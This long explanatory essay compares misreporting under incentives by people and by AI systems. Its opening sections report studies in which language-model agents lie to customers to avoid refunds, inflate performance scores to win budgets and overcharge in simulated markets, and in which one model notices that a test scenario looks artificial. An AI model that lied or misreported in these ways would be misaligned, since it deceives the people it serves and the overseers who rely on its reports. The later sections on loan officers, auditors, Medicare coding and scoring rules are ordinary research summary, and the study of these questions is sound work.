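An experimenter can't ask students what they rolled before giving them a reason to lie, because the answer would spoil the experiment. But the experimenter can ask a language model the question in one conversation and offer the incentive in another.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses this method in a test called KnownLieBench. A language model plays a customer-service agent in 112 cases, including retail refunds, health-insurance claims and debt collection. In 64 of them, a written rule entitles the customer to what they ask for, and in the other 48 the agent should refuse. Before each conversation, the model reads the rule and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the company owes. The main results cover only the entitled cases where the model answered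 this question correctly, so it can't have denied the entitlement out of ignorance.

The agent then reads one of three private notes and talks to a simulated customer. The control note asks the agent to follow the policy accurately. In the refund cases, the incentive note warns that a cash refund will count against the agent's performance record and tells the agent to avoid one "by any means available to you in the conversation", without mentioning lying. The instruction note orders the agent to deny the refund and gives examples of false explanations.

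Averaged over 18 models, agents made false claims in about 24% of cases under the incentive and 69% under the instruction. Under the control note, the rate was at most 2.1% for each of the 16 models with published control results. The models differed widely:

| Model | Control | Incentive only | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1% | 53.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.5% | 37.5% | 85.9% |
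| Grok-4.3 | 0.0% | 23.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.5% | 12.5% | 87.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 83.3% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7 lied at similar rates when told to, but when they had only an incentive to lie, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied about 15 times as often as MiniMax-M2.7. A company that tested only whether a model lies when told to would miss this difference.

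The 24% figure probably overstates how often an incentive alone leads models to lie about what they know. An agent could read "by any means" as permission to lie. In about a third of the conversations where an agent lied under the incentive, it told the customer about the remedy at some point, so the lie may have been about something else, such as an invented fee. Among 15 models with saved transcripts, leaving out those conversations lowers the rate from 21.9% to 14.7%. The grader was also a language model, though it agreed with human graders 93% of the time on a sample of 60 items.

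Agents lied about equally often to trusting and suspicious customers, even though suspicious customers caught far more lies. Among the 11 models that lied most, trusting customers detected 32% of lies under the incentive and suspicious ones 72%. This doesn't show that the models would ignore an audit, because the incentive note set no penalty for getting caught, so an agent that cared only about avoiding refunds had nothing to lose by lying.

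### Changing the goal and changing the stakes

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) varied the model's goal. Copies of GPT-5.1 acted as four sellers and four customers in a market resembling car repair. Each customer has a big or a small problem, and only the seller knows which. The full repair costs the seller 6 and fixes either problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and fixes only a small problem. A seller can undertreat, by using the cheap repair on a big problem, or overcharge, by doing the cheap repair and misreporting it on the bill as the full one.

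Erlei and Meub gave some sellers no objective and told others to maximize their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximize the two sides' total payoff. The table shows how often the sellers cheated in 16-round markets where customers couldn't recognize sellers from earlier rounds. The figures for people come from a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter with nearly the same rules.

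| Seller | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 99.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6.4% | 7.1% |

The same model went from cheating almost always to cheating rarely when one sentence in its prompt changed. Sellers with the total-payoff objective set prices so low that they lost money on average. With no objective, the model behaved much as it did with the selfish one, but its prompt still included instructions to play a participant and find a strategy, which may have suggested a game to win.

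A small, informal experiment with GPT-5 kept the goal fixed and varied the stakes. The model played a manager in a company's domestic projects group, which had a budget of $3 million. It had the group's true performance score, 71.3%, and could infer that a coming budget decision would favor the group only if the reported score was at least 90%. The experimenter ran each condition 50 times.

GPT-5 inflated the score in about 28% of runs when the group stood to lose $1 million and in about 64% when it stood to lose all $3 million. For gains of the same size, the rates were about 2% and 20%. GPT-5 never inflated the score when the budget would stay the same anyway, or when nothing suggested that the score would affect the decision. Framing mattered even when the amounts were identical. When a high score would lead to a budget of $4 million and a low score to $3 million, GPT-5 inflated the score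 in 26% of runs if the current budget was $4 million and in 2% if it was $3 million.

Unlike the people in the die-roll studies, GPT-5 lied more as the stakes rose. But the experiment used only one invented company, and with 50 runs, an observed rate of 64% is consistent with a true rate of about 50% to 76%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't show the same pattern. Sonnet 4.6 often remarked that the scenario looked artificial, so its honesty there may not carry over to real work. The older Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes inflated the score to just below the threshold, for example to 89.6%, so it lied and still didn't get the budget.

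### What counts as a payoff for a model?

The students in Zurich were paid real money, but the language models only read descriptions of their payoffs. GPT-5 never received a budget, and the customer-service agents had no performance record that a refund could damage. An experimenter can still test whether a described payoff affects a model's reports by changing the payoff and keeping the facts the same, as one would when testing a loan officer. By that test, the budget counted as a payoff for GPT-5, which stopped lying when its report couldn't affect the budget. This doesn't establish that GPT-5 wanted the money, since it may have been imitating a manager who would. In either case, a payer who relied on the report would get the same false number.

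These rates are harder to compare with those for people, because experiments with students measure the greed and scruples the students already have. In the repair market, Erlei and Meub wrote greed or scruples into the prompt, so the results mainly show how closely GPT-5.1 follows a stated objective. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, arguing that studies that give a model a hidden objective through prompting or training may not reflect how people really use these systems.

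Assigning a language model a goal doesn't always affect its lying the way a payment would. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation, gave them goals in story form and never mentioned deception. Agents with fully aligned goals deceived in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for agents with competing goals. If the goals worked like payments, the agents with competing goals should have had more reason to deceive.

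Training is closer to real pay, because rewards during training change how the model behaves later. Selection might have a similar effect, for instance if users keep choosing models that overstate their confidence. KnownLieBench trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on conversations that ended as the company wanted, and the model's rate of false claims under the incentive barely changed, from 51% to 52%. Training it on conversations where the customer got what the company owed lowered the rate to 40%. Only 10% of the original conversations ended as the company wanted, so the first kind of training had few examples, and heavier training might have had more effect.

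Repeated runs of one model also aren't equivalent to a sample of different people. The 389 Zurich students were separate individuals, some of whom would have been honest whatever they rolled, whereas fifty runs of GPT-5 differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. Nor do those runs show how much models differ from one another, and in KnownLieBench, rates of lying under the incentive ranged from zero to 53% across models.

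## What happens when professionals are paid by what they decide or report?

During Ohio's ban on alcohol in the 1920s, some village mayors tried people accused of breaking it and collected a fee for each conviction. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge with a "direct, personal, substantial" financial interest in convicting a defendant denies that defendant due process. The mayor who tried Tumey stood to earn $12 from convicting him. A year later, in *Dugan v. Ohio*, the Court upheld a conviction by a mayor who drew the same salary whether he convicted or acquitted.

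The Court did not have to show that the fee had changed any verdict. Measuring that would require comparing how mayors judge similar cases under different kinds of pay. Researchers have made such comparisons for loan officers and pollution auditors, but they have relied on indirect methods for American health insurers, which earn more when their customers look sicker.

### Indian loan officers under three contracts

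Cole and colleagues recruited 206 loan officers from Indian banks, with a median of ten years' experience. The officers judged real small-business loan applications that a bank had already processed, and they saw only what the bank had known at the time. Each session covered six files: four loans that performed, one that defaulted, and one application that the bank had turned down, which counted as a bad loan for the officer's pay. The officers didn't know this mix.

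The experimenters assigned one of these contracts at random for each session. Amounts are in rupees. Officers also received 100 for attending, and the median officer earned about 125 an hour at work.

| Contract | Approve, loan performs | Approve, loan defaults | Decline | Pay for six correct decisions | Pay for approving all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 80 |
| High-powered | 50 | −100 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
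| Origination bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 120 |

Under the high-powered contract, an officer who maximizes expected pay will approve anyone whose repayment probability is above two-thirds, compared with one-half under the baseline. Under the origination bonus, the officer will approve everyone and has no reason to review the applications.

The officers' actual decisions, leaving out sessions in which the experimenters delayed payment or gave officers extra money that they could lose, were as follows:

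| | Baseline | High-powered | Origination bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files approved | 72% | 69% | 84% |
| Correct decisions | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Performing loans declined | 22% | 25% | 13% |
| Defaulting loans declined | 28% | 39% | 19% |
| Bank-rejected applications declined | 51% | 48% | 29% |
| Bank's profit per approved loan | $693 | $801 | $648 |
| Bank's profit per file judged | $530 | $576 | $555 |

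The share of correct decisions is almost the same under all three contracts. It is below the 67% an officer would have scored by approving every file, since four files in six were good. A bank that looked only at this number would conclude that the contract made no difference.

In the other rows, officers on the baseline contract declined 28% of the loans that defaulted and 22% of those that performed, a gap of six percentage points. Under the origination bonus, both rates fell, to 19% and 13%, but the gap stayed at six points. The bonus seems to have made officers more lenient without making them any worse at telling good loans from bad. Under the high-powered contract, the gap widened to 14 points, so those officers were better at telling them apart.

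Cole and colleagues also estimated these effects after adjusting for differences between sessions and officers. The origination bonus raised approvals by about eight percentage points. The high-powered contract made officers 11 points less likely to approve a loan that went on to default, but this estimate shrinks to six points and loses statistical significance when the comparison holds the officer and the file constant. The high-powered contract also raised the bank's profit per approved loan by $149 to $176, on a median loan of about $6,400.

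Officers on the high-powered contract also worked harder, opening about 0.4 more sections of each file, from an average of five. In some sessions officers had to pay 3 rupees for most sections, and the high-powered contract still led them to buy more information. The origination bonus had no clear effect on effort, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out.

Under the origination bonus, an officer who cared only about money would have approved every application without reading any of the file. Instead, officers opened four or five sections of each file on average and declined 16% of applications, giving up about 19 of the 120 rupees they could have earned in a session. Like the students who rolled dice in private, they took only part of the available gain. Cole and colleagues attribute this restraint partly to career concerns, since a loan officer may want to be known for good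 judgement even without being paid for it.

### Did the bonus cost the bank money?

The origination bonus did not clearly reduce the bank's profits. Profit per approved loan was $45 lower than under the baseline contract, but profit per file judged was $25 higher, and neither difference is statistically significant in the adjusted estimates. Most applicants repaid, and the loans carried interest of 15% to 30% a year, so rejecting a good borrower was expensive. The baseline contract may have made officers stricter than was profitable for this bank.

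But the profit figures exclude applications the bank had originally rejected, because nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. Officers on the origination bonus approved 71% of these applications, compared with 49% under the baseline, so the true cost of the bonus could be higher. In the sessions where officers had to pay for information, the bonus lowered profit per approved loan by $166.

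A bank that pays loan officers for loan performance has to wait to see how the loans perform. To test the effect of this delay, Cole and colleagues postponed some payments by three months. With the delay, the high-powered contract no longer led officers to buy more information. The delay weakened the effect of the origination bonus much less, and the bonus still raised approvals by eight or nine percentage points. The loss per approved loan fell from $166 to $55, so the delay may have made the bonus less harmful, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

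In other sessions, officers on the high-powered contract started with 200 rupees that they would lose if they approved bad loans. This was enough to cover the worst possible result, so officers bore the whole penalty for their mistakes. They approved slightly fewer loans and read slightly more, but neither change was statistically significant.

Effort varied more between officers than between contracts. An officer at the 75th percentile of effort opened 45% more sections than one at the 25th, while the high-powered contract raised effort by 23% over the baseline contract.

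### Did the pay change what officers believed?

Besides approving or declining each application, the officers rated the applicant's creditworthiness from 0 to 100. The ratings did not affect pay, and Cole and colleagues told the officers that neither the laboratory staff nor their employers would look at the ratings. The ratings should therefore be close to what the officers believed.

Officers on the origination bonus gave ratings 0.145 standard deviations higher than officers on the baseline, or about two points out of 100. But when Cole and colleagues compared ratings by the same officers and of the same files, the difference fell to 0.006 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.08. The two-point difference may therefore reflect chance differences in which officers worked under the bonus and which files they rated.

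A 2012 version of the paper provides better evidence that pay affects ratings. In it, Cole and colleagues report on two further contracts, which paid 50 or 100 rupees for an approved loan that performed and nothing otherwise. Because declining a loan paid nothing and a default carried no penalty, the officer again did best by approving everyone. Approvals rose by 9 to 15 percentage points, and ratings by up to 0.3 standard deviations, or nearly five points. The increase in ratings was statistically significant in every comparison the researchers made. In the later article, they moved the two contracts to an appendix. They still give the 0.3 figure in the introduction and attribute it to pay for volume, but the largest increase in the main table is 0.16.

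Cole and colleagues offer three explanations for the higher ratings. Officers who read less of a file find fewer problems in it. Officers may also raise the rating of a loan they intend to approve, so that the rating doesn't contradict the approval. Or they may persuade themselves that the loans they want to approve are good.

Only the second explanation involves a false statement. An officer who missed a problem, or who came to believe that the applicant was sound, gave an honest rating. Researchers usually test for misreporting by varying the pay, but this works only if pay doesn't change beliefs, and here it may have. In all three cases, the loans that officers approve under generous incentives may look safer on paper than those they approve under strict ones, so the bank can't use the ratings to judge the effect of its bonus.

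Cole and colleagues asked loan officers to use their best judgement, so an officer who expected a borrower to default but approved the loan to earn the bonus was misreporting. The experiment doesn't show how many approvals were misreports.

### A US bank that began paying for volume

Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, studied a similar change at one of the largest commercial banks in the United States. Until 2005 the bank paid its small-business loan officers in New England a fixed salary. It then cut the salaries of about half of them by 20% and added a bonus, hoping they would find new customers. Half of an officer's bonus score depended on the dollars lent, a quarter on the number of loans, and a quarter on how fast the officer made decisions. As a safeguard, officers lost their eligibility for the bonus if reviewers judged the underwriting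 unsatisfactory in more than 5% of the loans they approved.

Past mergers had left the bank with two personnel computer systems, and it introduced the bonus only for officers on one of them. Because the officers weren't chosen at random, existing differences between the two groups could have undermined the comparison, but Agarwal and Ben-David found no significant difference between the groups' applications or loans in 2004. The data cover more than 30,000 applications and more than 130 officers in 2004 and 2005.

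Under the bonus, the number of loans rose by 31% and their average size by 15%. Officers also cut about three days from a decision time of about 40 days. But 5.2% of the loans fell at least 90 days behind on payments within a year, compared with 4.2% in the control group. The published article gives this increase as 24%. A regression that adjusts for officer, industry and month gives 28%, the headline figure in an earlier version, Agarwal and Ben-David's *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014).

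The officers found hardly any new business. In the detailed analysis, the number of applications rose by less than 1% and the average amount requested by less than 2%, and neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero, although the published abstract states that the officers attracted new applications. The extra lending came from applications they would have received anyway. They approved 59% of applications, compared with 44% to 51% in the control group. They also lent more than the applicant had asked for in 17% of loans, compared with about 3.5% in the control group.

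The approved loans looked no riskier on paper than those in the control group, with similar credit scores, interest rates and risk ratings from the officers. But the bonus changed how officers used this information. Bankers call a credit score hard information because anyone at the bank can check it. An officer's impression from an interview is soft information, which entered the file at this bank mainly through the risk rating. Under the bonus, credit scores had nearly twice as much influence on approvals, while the influence of the officer's rating fell by two-thirds and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

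### Why the default model failed

Agarwal and Ben-David used the 2004 records to build a model that predicted default from credit scores, collateral and the amount requested, then applied it to loans made in 2005. The model predicted defaults among the loans of salaried officers but not among those of officers on the bonus.

The model failed mainly on loans larger than the applicant had requested. For loans at or below the requested amount, it worked about equally well in both groups. Officers on a fixed salary rarely lent more than requested, and in 2004 all officers were on a fixed salary, so the records used to build the model contained few examples of such loans. Past records may therefore become unreliable for monitoring officers once a bank changes how it pays them.

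The bank's risk managers reviewed the trial every month and noticed the higher defaults after about a year. They recommended ending the trial, and the bank put everyone back on a fixed salary in 2006. Reviewing approved loans had not prevented the rise in defaults, perhaps because the reviewers saw the same paperwork, which looked sound.

### Misreporting or laxer judgement?

The extra defaults may come from officers who lied or from officers who didn't learn enough about the borrower. Suppose a shop owner has a good credit score but is about to lose their main customer. An officer who learns this in the interview and leaves it out of the risk rating is misreporting. An officer hurrying to earn the speed bonus may never ask, and so may rate the loan honestly without knowing about the problem. Either way, the loan looks normal on paper but is more likely to default.

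Agarwal and Ben-David found that worse ratings went with more defaults in the control group but not in the bonus group. This could happen if officers in the bonus group hid bad news or if they stopped looking for it. The bank's data can't show which, because they contain the officers' ratings but not what the officers knew. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers overlooked unfavourable soft information, which fits both explanations. Some of the extra defaults didn't require a false statement, since lending people more than they ask for makes the loan harder to repay.

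In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl found clearer evidence of misreporting at a bank that took the lending decision away from its loan officers. The bank paid officers by volume, and they entered hard information about each applicant into a system that accepted only scores above a cutoff. When an application fell short, officers often entered it again with different figures until it passed. They did this more often for applications close to the cutoff, and their behaviour changed when the bank moved the cutoff.

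Berg and colleagues found that loans with more attempts were more likely to default than others with the same score. If officers had only been correcting mistyped figures, the new scores should have been more accurate, and these loans should have been no riskier than the others. The finding therefore suggests that at least some of the new figures were false. It also means that a bank can't prevent misreporting just by replacing its officers' judgement with a formula if the officers still supply the numbers that go into it.

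### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The loan officers worked for the bank that relied on their reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, by contrast, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the readings to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

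Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Some plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the experiment made four changes:

| Change | What it did to the auditor's incentives |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors to plants | A plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor with repeat business |
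| A flat fee from a central pool | The plant no longer controlled the auditor's income |
| Backchecks, in which a second team repeated 20% of the readings | An auditor could expect someone to check one reading in five |
| Extra pay for accuracy, added later | Reports that matched the backchecks earned more |

Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, although the true readings were typically higher. A fixed target produces this kind of clustering. In the control group, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant complied with the limit. The new system cut such reports by 80%, which would leave about 6%.

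This is stronger evidence of misreporting than the bank studies provide, because the researchers could compare reports with independent measurements. Faulty instruments would produce errors in both directions, but these errors favoured the plants. They also became much rarer when the plants stopped controlling the auditors' pay. Some of the improvement may still have come from effort, since some auditors may have been making up plausible readings without visiting the plants. The backchecks gave auditors a reason both to take measurements and to report them accurately.

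Pollution also fell at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. If readings followed a bell curve, this would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The plants had no new pollution limits to meet, so they probably polluted less because accurate reports made the regulator more likely to learn of violations. False reports had therefore allowed more pollution as well as misleading the regulator.

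The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the same plants received all of them. The accuracy pay started later than the others, but comparing results before and after it started would not isolate its effect, because auditors had also had more time to learn that the backchecks were real. Testing every combination of the four changes would take 16 groups of only about 30 plants each. A regulator who adopted only the flat fee or only the backchecks to save money could not assume that false reports would fall by 80%.

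### Diagnoses in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US government's health insurance program for older people and some people with disabilities. Its members can stay in the traditional program, in which the government mostly pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join a private plan through Medicare Advantage. The government pays a private plan a set amount for each member, multiplied by a risk score that depends largely on the member's diagnoses. Without this adjustment, plans would lose money on sick people and try to avoid them. But the plans submit the diagnoses, so they can raise their income by reporting more of them. Doctors in the traditional program usually aren't paid more for recording an extra diagnosis.

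Comparing the average risk scores of the two groups won't show how much the payments affect reporting, because the groups differ in health. If healthier people tend to join private plans, the plans' average score could look normal even if the plans exaggerated every member's illnesses.

Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by looking at everyone on Medicare in a local area, whichever program they were in. When people move from one program to the other, the health of the area's whole population stays the same, so its average risk score should too if both programs record diagnoses in the same way.

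Suppose a county has 1,000 people on Medicare with an average score of 1.00, and 100 people of average health move from the traditional program to private plans. If private plans give the same people scores 10% higher, those 100 people now average 1.10 and the county average rises to 1.01. A researcher can recover the 10% by dividing the 0.01 rise in the average score by the 0.10 rise in the private share.

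Using this approach, Geruso and Layton estimated that people in private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in the traditional program. They assumed that people in an area don't become sicker for other reasons just as private plans expand there. The difference was larger for plans with closer ties to the doctors who treated their members. This makes sense, because an insurer gains from extra diagnoses but needs doctors to record them, so it has to give doctors a reason to do so.

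### The latest official estimate

MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, published its most recent estimate in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). It projects that the government will spend 14% more on people in private plans in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare, or $76 billion more.

Most of this money comes from favourable selection, not from what plans report. Favourable selection means that people who join private plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict, and MedPAC attributes about 11 percentage points to it. Heavier recording of diagnoses, which MedPAC calls coding intensity, accounts for about four points, according to the medical news publisher HMP Global Learning Network. The figures are rounded, but four points would be worth roughly $20 billion a year.

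This estimate isn't directly comparable with Geruso and Layton's. They measured the effect on risk scores, while MedPAC measures the effect on spending, and Medicare already reduces private plans' scores by a fixed percentage to offset heavier coding. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a revised formula for calculating risk scores has curbed coding intensity since 2024. Plans may still report as many diagnoses as before, because a new formula can lower scores by giving the same diagnoses less weight.

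The size of the coding effect is in dispute. *MedPAC - with a grain of salt* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis that puts coding intensity at only 1.5% to 2%. The alliance has an interest in a low number because insurers back it, as Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* notes. But the analysis is by leaders of the federal agency that runs Medicare and pays the plans, and the agency has no obvious reason to understate its overpayments. If the two estimates measure the same thing, they differ by more than $10 billion a year.

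In a reply to critics published by the USC Schaeffer Center, Chernew and Masi of MedPAC defend the commission's estimate but agree that the effects of coding and selection are difficult to separate. MedPAC acknowledges that it often cannot identify every cause from the available data.

### More complete or less true?

Insurers reply that their records are more complete, not false. Doctors in the traditional program have little financial reason to record every condition, so they leave some out. If a private plan sends a nurse to a member's home and the nurse finds untreated diabetes, the plan's report of it is true. It is therefore not a misreport by the definition used here, even though the plan looked for diabetes because it is paid more for finding it.

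The estimates above can't refute this reply, because they compare what private plans record with what the traditional program would have recorded for the same people, and either record could be wrong. A 10% difference could mean that private plans invent diagnoses, that the traditional program misses real ones, or both. According to HMP Global Learning Network, commission member Scott Sarran told a meeting that the system creates "irresistible incentives to play the game", but an incentive to exaggerate doesn't show how much of the extra coding is false.

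The government can pay too much even if every extra diagnosis is true. It sets the payment for each diagnosis using the costs of patients in the traditional program. Suppose a disease adds $6,000 a year to the cost of treating a severe case and $2,000 to the cost of a mild one, and doctors in the traditional program record only the severe cases. The payment for the diagnosis will then be about $6,000, and a private plan that also records mild cases will receive roughly $4,000 more for each one than the disease adds to its costs.

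This is why MedPAC argues that heavier coding leads Medicare to overpay, whatever the reason for the coding. The insurers' defence makes little difference to the budget but a great deal to the remedy. Checking diagnoses against medical records could catch a plan that invents them, but if the diagnoses are true and the formula overprices them, the government would have to change the formula.

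## Does paying for accuracy work when the report also decides something?

A bank could replace its officers' commissions with a proper scoring rule, under which an agent expects to earn most by stating its true belief. But this works only if the report affects the agent's income through the score alone. When the payer also uses the report to make a decision, the report can determine which outcomes the payer sees and scores. It can also bring the agent other benefits, such as a commission or a place on a project.

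### When the payer sees only the chosen project

Suppose a company can fund one of two projects and asks an analyst how likely each is to succeed. The analyst believes that project A has a 0.6 chance and project B a 0.1 chance. The company funds the project with the higher reported chance and later pays the analyst the quadratic score, 1 minus the squared error, for the report on that project. The company never learns how the other project would have done, so it can't score that report.

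| Report on A | Report on B | Project funded | Analyst's expected payout | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | A | 0.76 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | B | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | B | 0.65 | 0.1 |

The analyst earns most by understating the chance that A, the better project, will succeed. An honest report on a project with success probability p has an expected score of 1 − p(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises as p approaches 0 or 1. The analyst therefore wants the company to fund B, which is more predictable because it is almost certain to fail. Understating A doesn't reduce the analyst's payment, because the company funds B and never tests the report on A. Exaggerating B would reduce it, because the company does test that report.

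This analyst will also look more accurate in the company's records than an honest analyst would. The company can check only the report on project B, which is honest and has an expected Brier score of 0.09. An honest analyst would be scored on project A and average 0.24.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a similar problem in an intensive care unit. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If a forecaster reports both figures honestly, the unit gives the care, and the forecaster's expected score under the quadratic rule is 0.84. If the forecaster instead claims that the chance of dying is above 90% even with the care, the unit withholds it, and the expected score rises to 0.91.

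Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, proved that a payer who always picks the option with the best forecast can't prevent this misreporting with any scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike. But the payer can get a single agent to reveal the best option by paying more for outcomes the payer prefers. In the example, the company could add a bonus of 1 whenever the funded project succeeds. The analyst would then expect 0.76 + 0.6 = 1.36 from A and 0.91 + 0.1 = 1.01 from B. An honest report now has an expected payout of 1 + p², where p is the chance of success, so the payout rises with p. With any smaller bonus, there would still be some pairs of projects for which the analyst could earn more by lying.

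The analyst still has no reason to report carefully on the project that isn't chosen. The company must also put a value on every outcome, which is easy when the only outcomes are success and failure but, as Hudson points out, often difficult when there are many.

### Decision markets and the case for a lottery

The bonus stops working when there are several forecasters. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which forecasters predict the results of each option before the payer chooses one. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues study a version in which forecasters take turns revising a published forecast. Each forecaster earns the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced, but only for the option the payer chooses.

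In their example, a manager will hire one of two developers. The published forecasts give A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. A forecaster believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If the forecaster corrects only A's figure, the manager hires B and the forecaster earns nothing. If the forecaster also lowers B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, and under the quadratic rule the forecaster expects to earn 0.01 for improving A's forecast. A bonus for success wouldn't help, because the old forecast would earn the same bonus and the two would cancel out.

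Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can make honest reporting the best choice in a decision market if the payer always takes the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any payer who gives some option no chance of being chosen, since forecasts for that option are never tested. They also showed that the payer can restore honesty by drawing the option from a lottery in which every option has some chance, then dividing the score by the chosen option's probability.

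Suppose the company funds the project with the higher report 90% of the time and the other project 10% of the time. It divides the analyst's score on the funded project by the probability of funding that project, so when A has the higher report, a score on A is multiplied by 1/0.9 and a score on B by 10. The expected payout is then the sum of the two expected scores, 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67, whichever project has the higher report. Reporting A at 0.05 lowers the expected score on A to 0.46 without raising the expected score on B.

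With the lottery, the funded project succeeds with probability 0.55 instead of 0.6. The company could favour A more strongly, but the rare payments would grow. If B had a 1% chance of being chosen, the company might have to pay 100 for a good forecast on it. Chen and colleagues prove that the payer's worst possible loss grows without limit as any option's chance of being chosen approaches zero. If the forecasts for an option could cost up to 1 before dividing by that chance, a payer with a budget of 20 would have to give every option at least a 5% chance, which is impossible with more than 20 options.

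*Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that transfers this risk to a third party. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes a market in which forecasters trade securities. It has the same expected payoffs as the scoring-rule version, though the actual payoffs may be spread differently.

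The manager also has to honor the lottery's result, which will sometimes mean hiring the developer the forecasts suggest is slower. Chen and colleagues call this "simply not credible behavior". If forecasters expect the manager to ignore the lottery, they again have a reason to lie.

Even honest forecasts can mislead a payer about a decision's effects. Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias* explains that decision markets estimate what will happen if the payer makes a certain choice, which may differ from what that choice causes. For example, if a board would dismiss its chief executive only after discovering hidden losses, traders will forecast a low share price after a dismissal, even if dismissing the executive would help the company. Deciding by lottery would help here too, because a dismissal would then reveal nothing about hidden losses.

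### Making forecasters compete

Hudson avoids the lottery by paying each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose two forecasters both know that project A has a 0.6 chance of success and project B a 0.1 chance, and the company uses the higher report for each project. If both are honest, the company funds A and each earns zero. If one reports 0.05 for A, the company still funds A because the other reported 0.6, and the liar expects to lose 0.30.

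If both forecasters report 0.05 for A, the company funds B and each earns zero. But either forecaster could then gain 0.30 by telling the truth about A, so the shared lie isn't stable. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the company toward a predictable project, because doing so raises both scores by the same amount.

Hudson proves that when two or more forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest, the payer picks the best option in every equilibrium. Among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can achieve that. If the payer averages the reports instead of using the most optimistic one, the proof covers only two forecasters. With three or more, they might all understate the best option, and no single forecaster could raise the average enough to correct it.

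The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose two forecasters both know that project B has a 0.8 chance of success, but the first believes A has a 0.7 chance and expects the second to report 0.5 for it. If both report honestly, the company funds B and each earns zero. If the first reports 0.81 for A, the company funds A and the first expects to earn 0.028. Competition therefore doesn't stop a forecaster from steering the payer toward an option that the forecaster knows more about than the others do.

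Competition also gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be accurate about options the payer doesn't choose. Because the scores add up to zero, forecasters with no advantage over their rivals expect to earn nothing, so the payer would probably have to add a fixed fee to attract them.

Hudson tested the idea by training small neural networks to advise a simulated payer with eight options. Networks trained on an ordinary score learned to steer the payer toward predictable options. Their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen option but less accurate across all options, and the payer's gains levelled off. Networks trained on the zero-sum score became more accurate on both measures, and the payer did better. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation by networks that had already learned to steer the payer. But each network competed only against itself or a slightly altered version,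 so the experiment provides little evidence about rivals with different information.

### When the agent has a stake in the decision

Competition can offset what a forecaster gains from a more predictable score, but not a bribe or a commission. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes) considers a city that asks experts for the probability of an extreme weather event before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. The city can score every report because it will learn whether the event happens no matter how much it spends. But one expert may have ties to a construction company, and another may own property that a barrier would devalue.

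Suppose the city spends $100 million times the probability reported by its only expert. The expert receives 0.1% of that spending, and the city also pays the expert up to $1 million under the quadratic rule. Reporting 0.05 above the expert's true estimate raises spending by $5 million, which earns the expert $5,000 and lowers the expected score payment by $2,500. This exaggeration maximizes the expert's expected total payment. Doubling the score payment reduces the exaggeration to 0.025, but as with the branch manager's sales bonus, no finite payment eliminates it.

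Wüthrich and colleagues show that better payment rules can't avoid this problem. Let β be the payer's budget for score payments, and let γ be the sum of the agents' stakes, each as a share of the amount spent. For small stakes, the error in the decision can reach at least roughly γ/β times a measure of how strongly the decision responds to reports. This measure is zero only if the payer ignores the reports.

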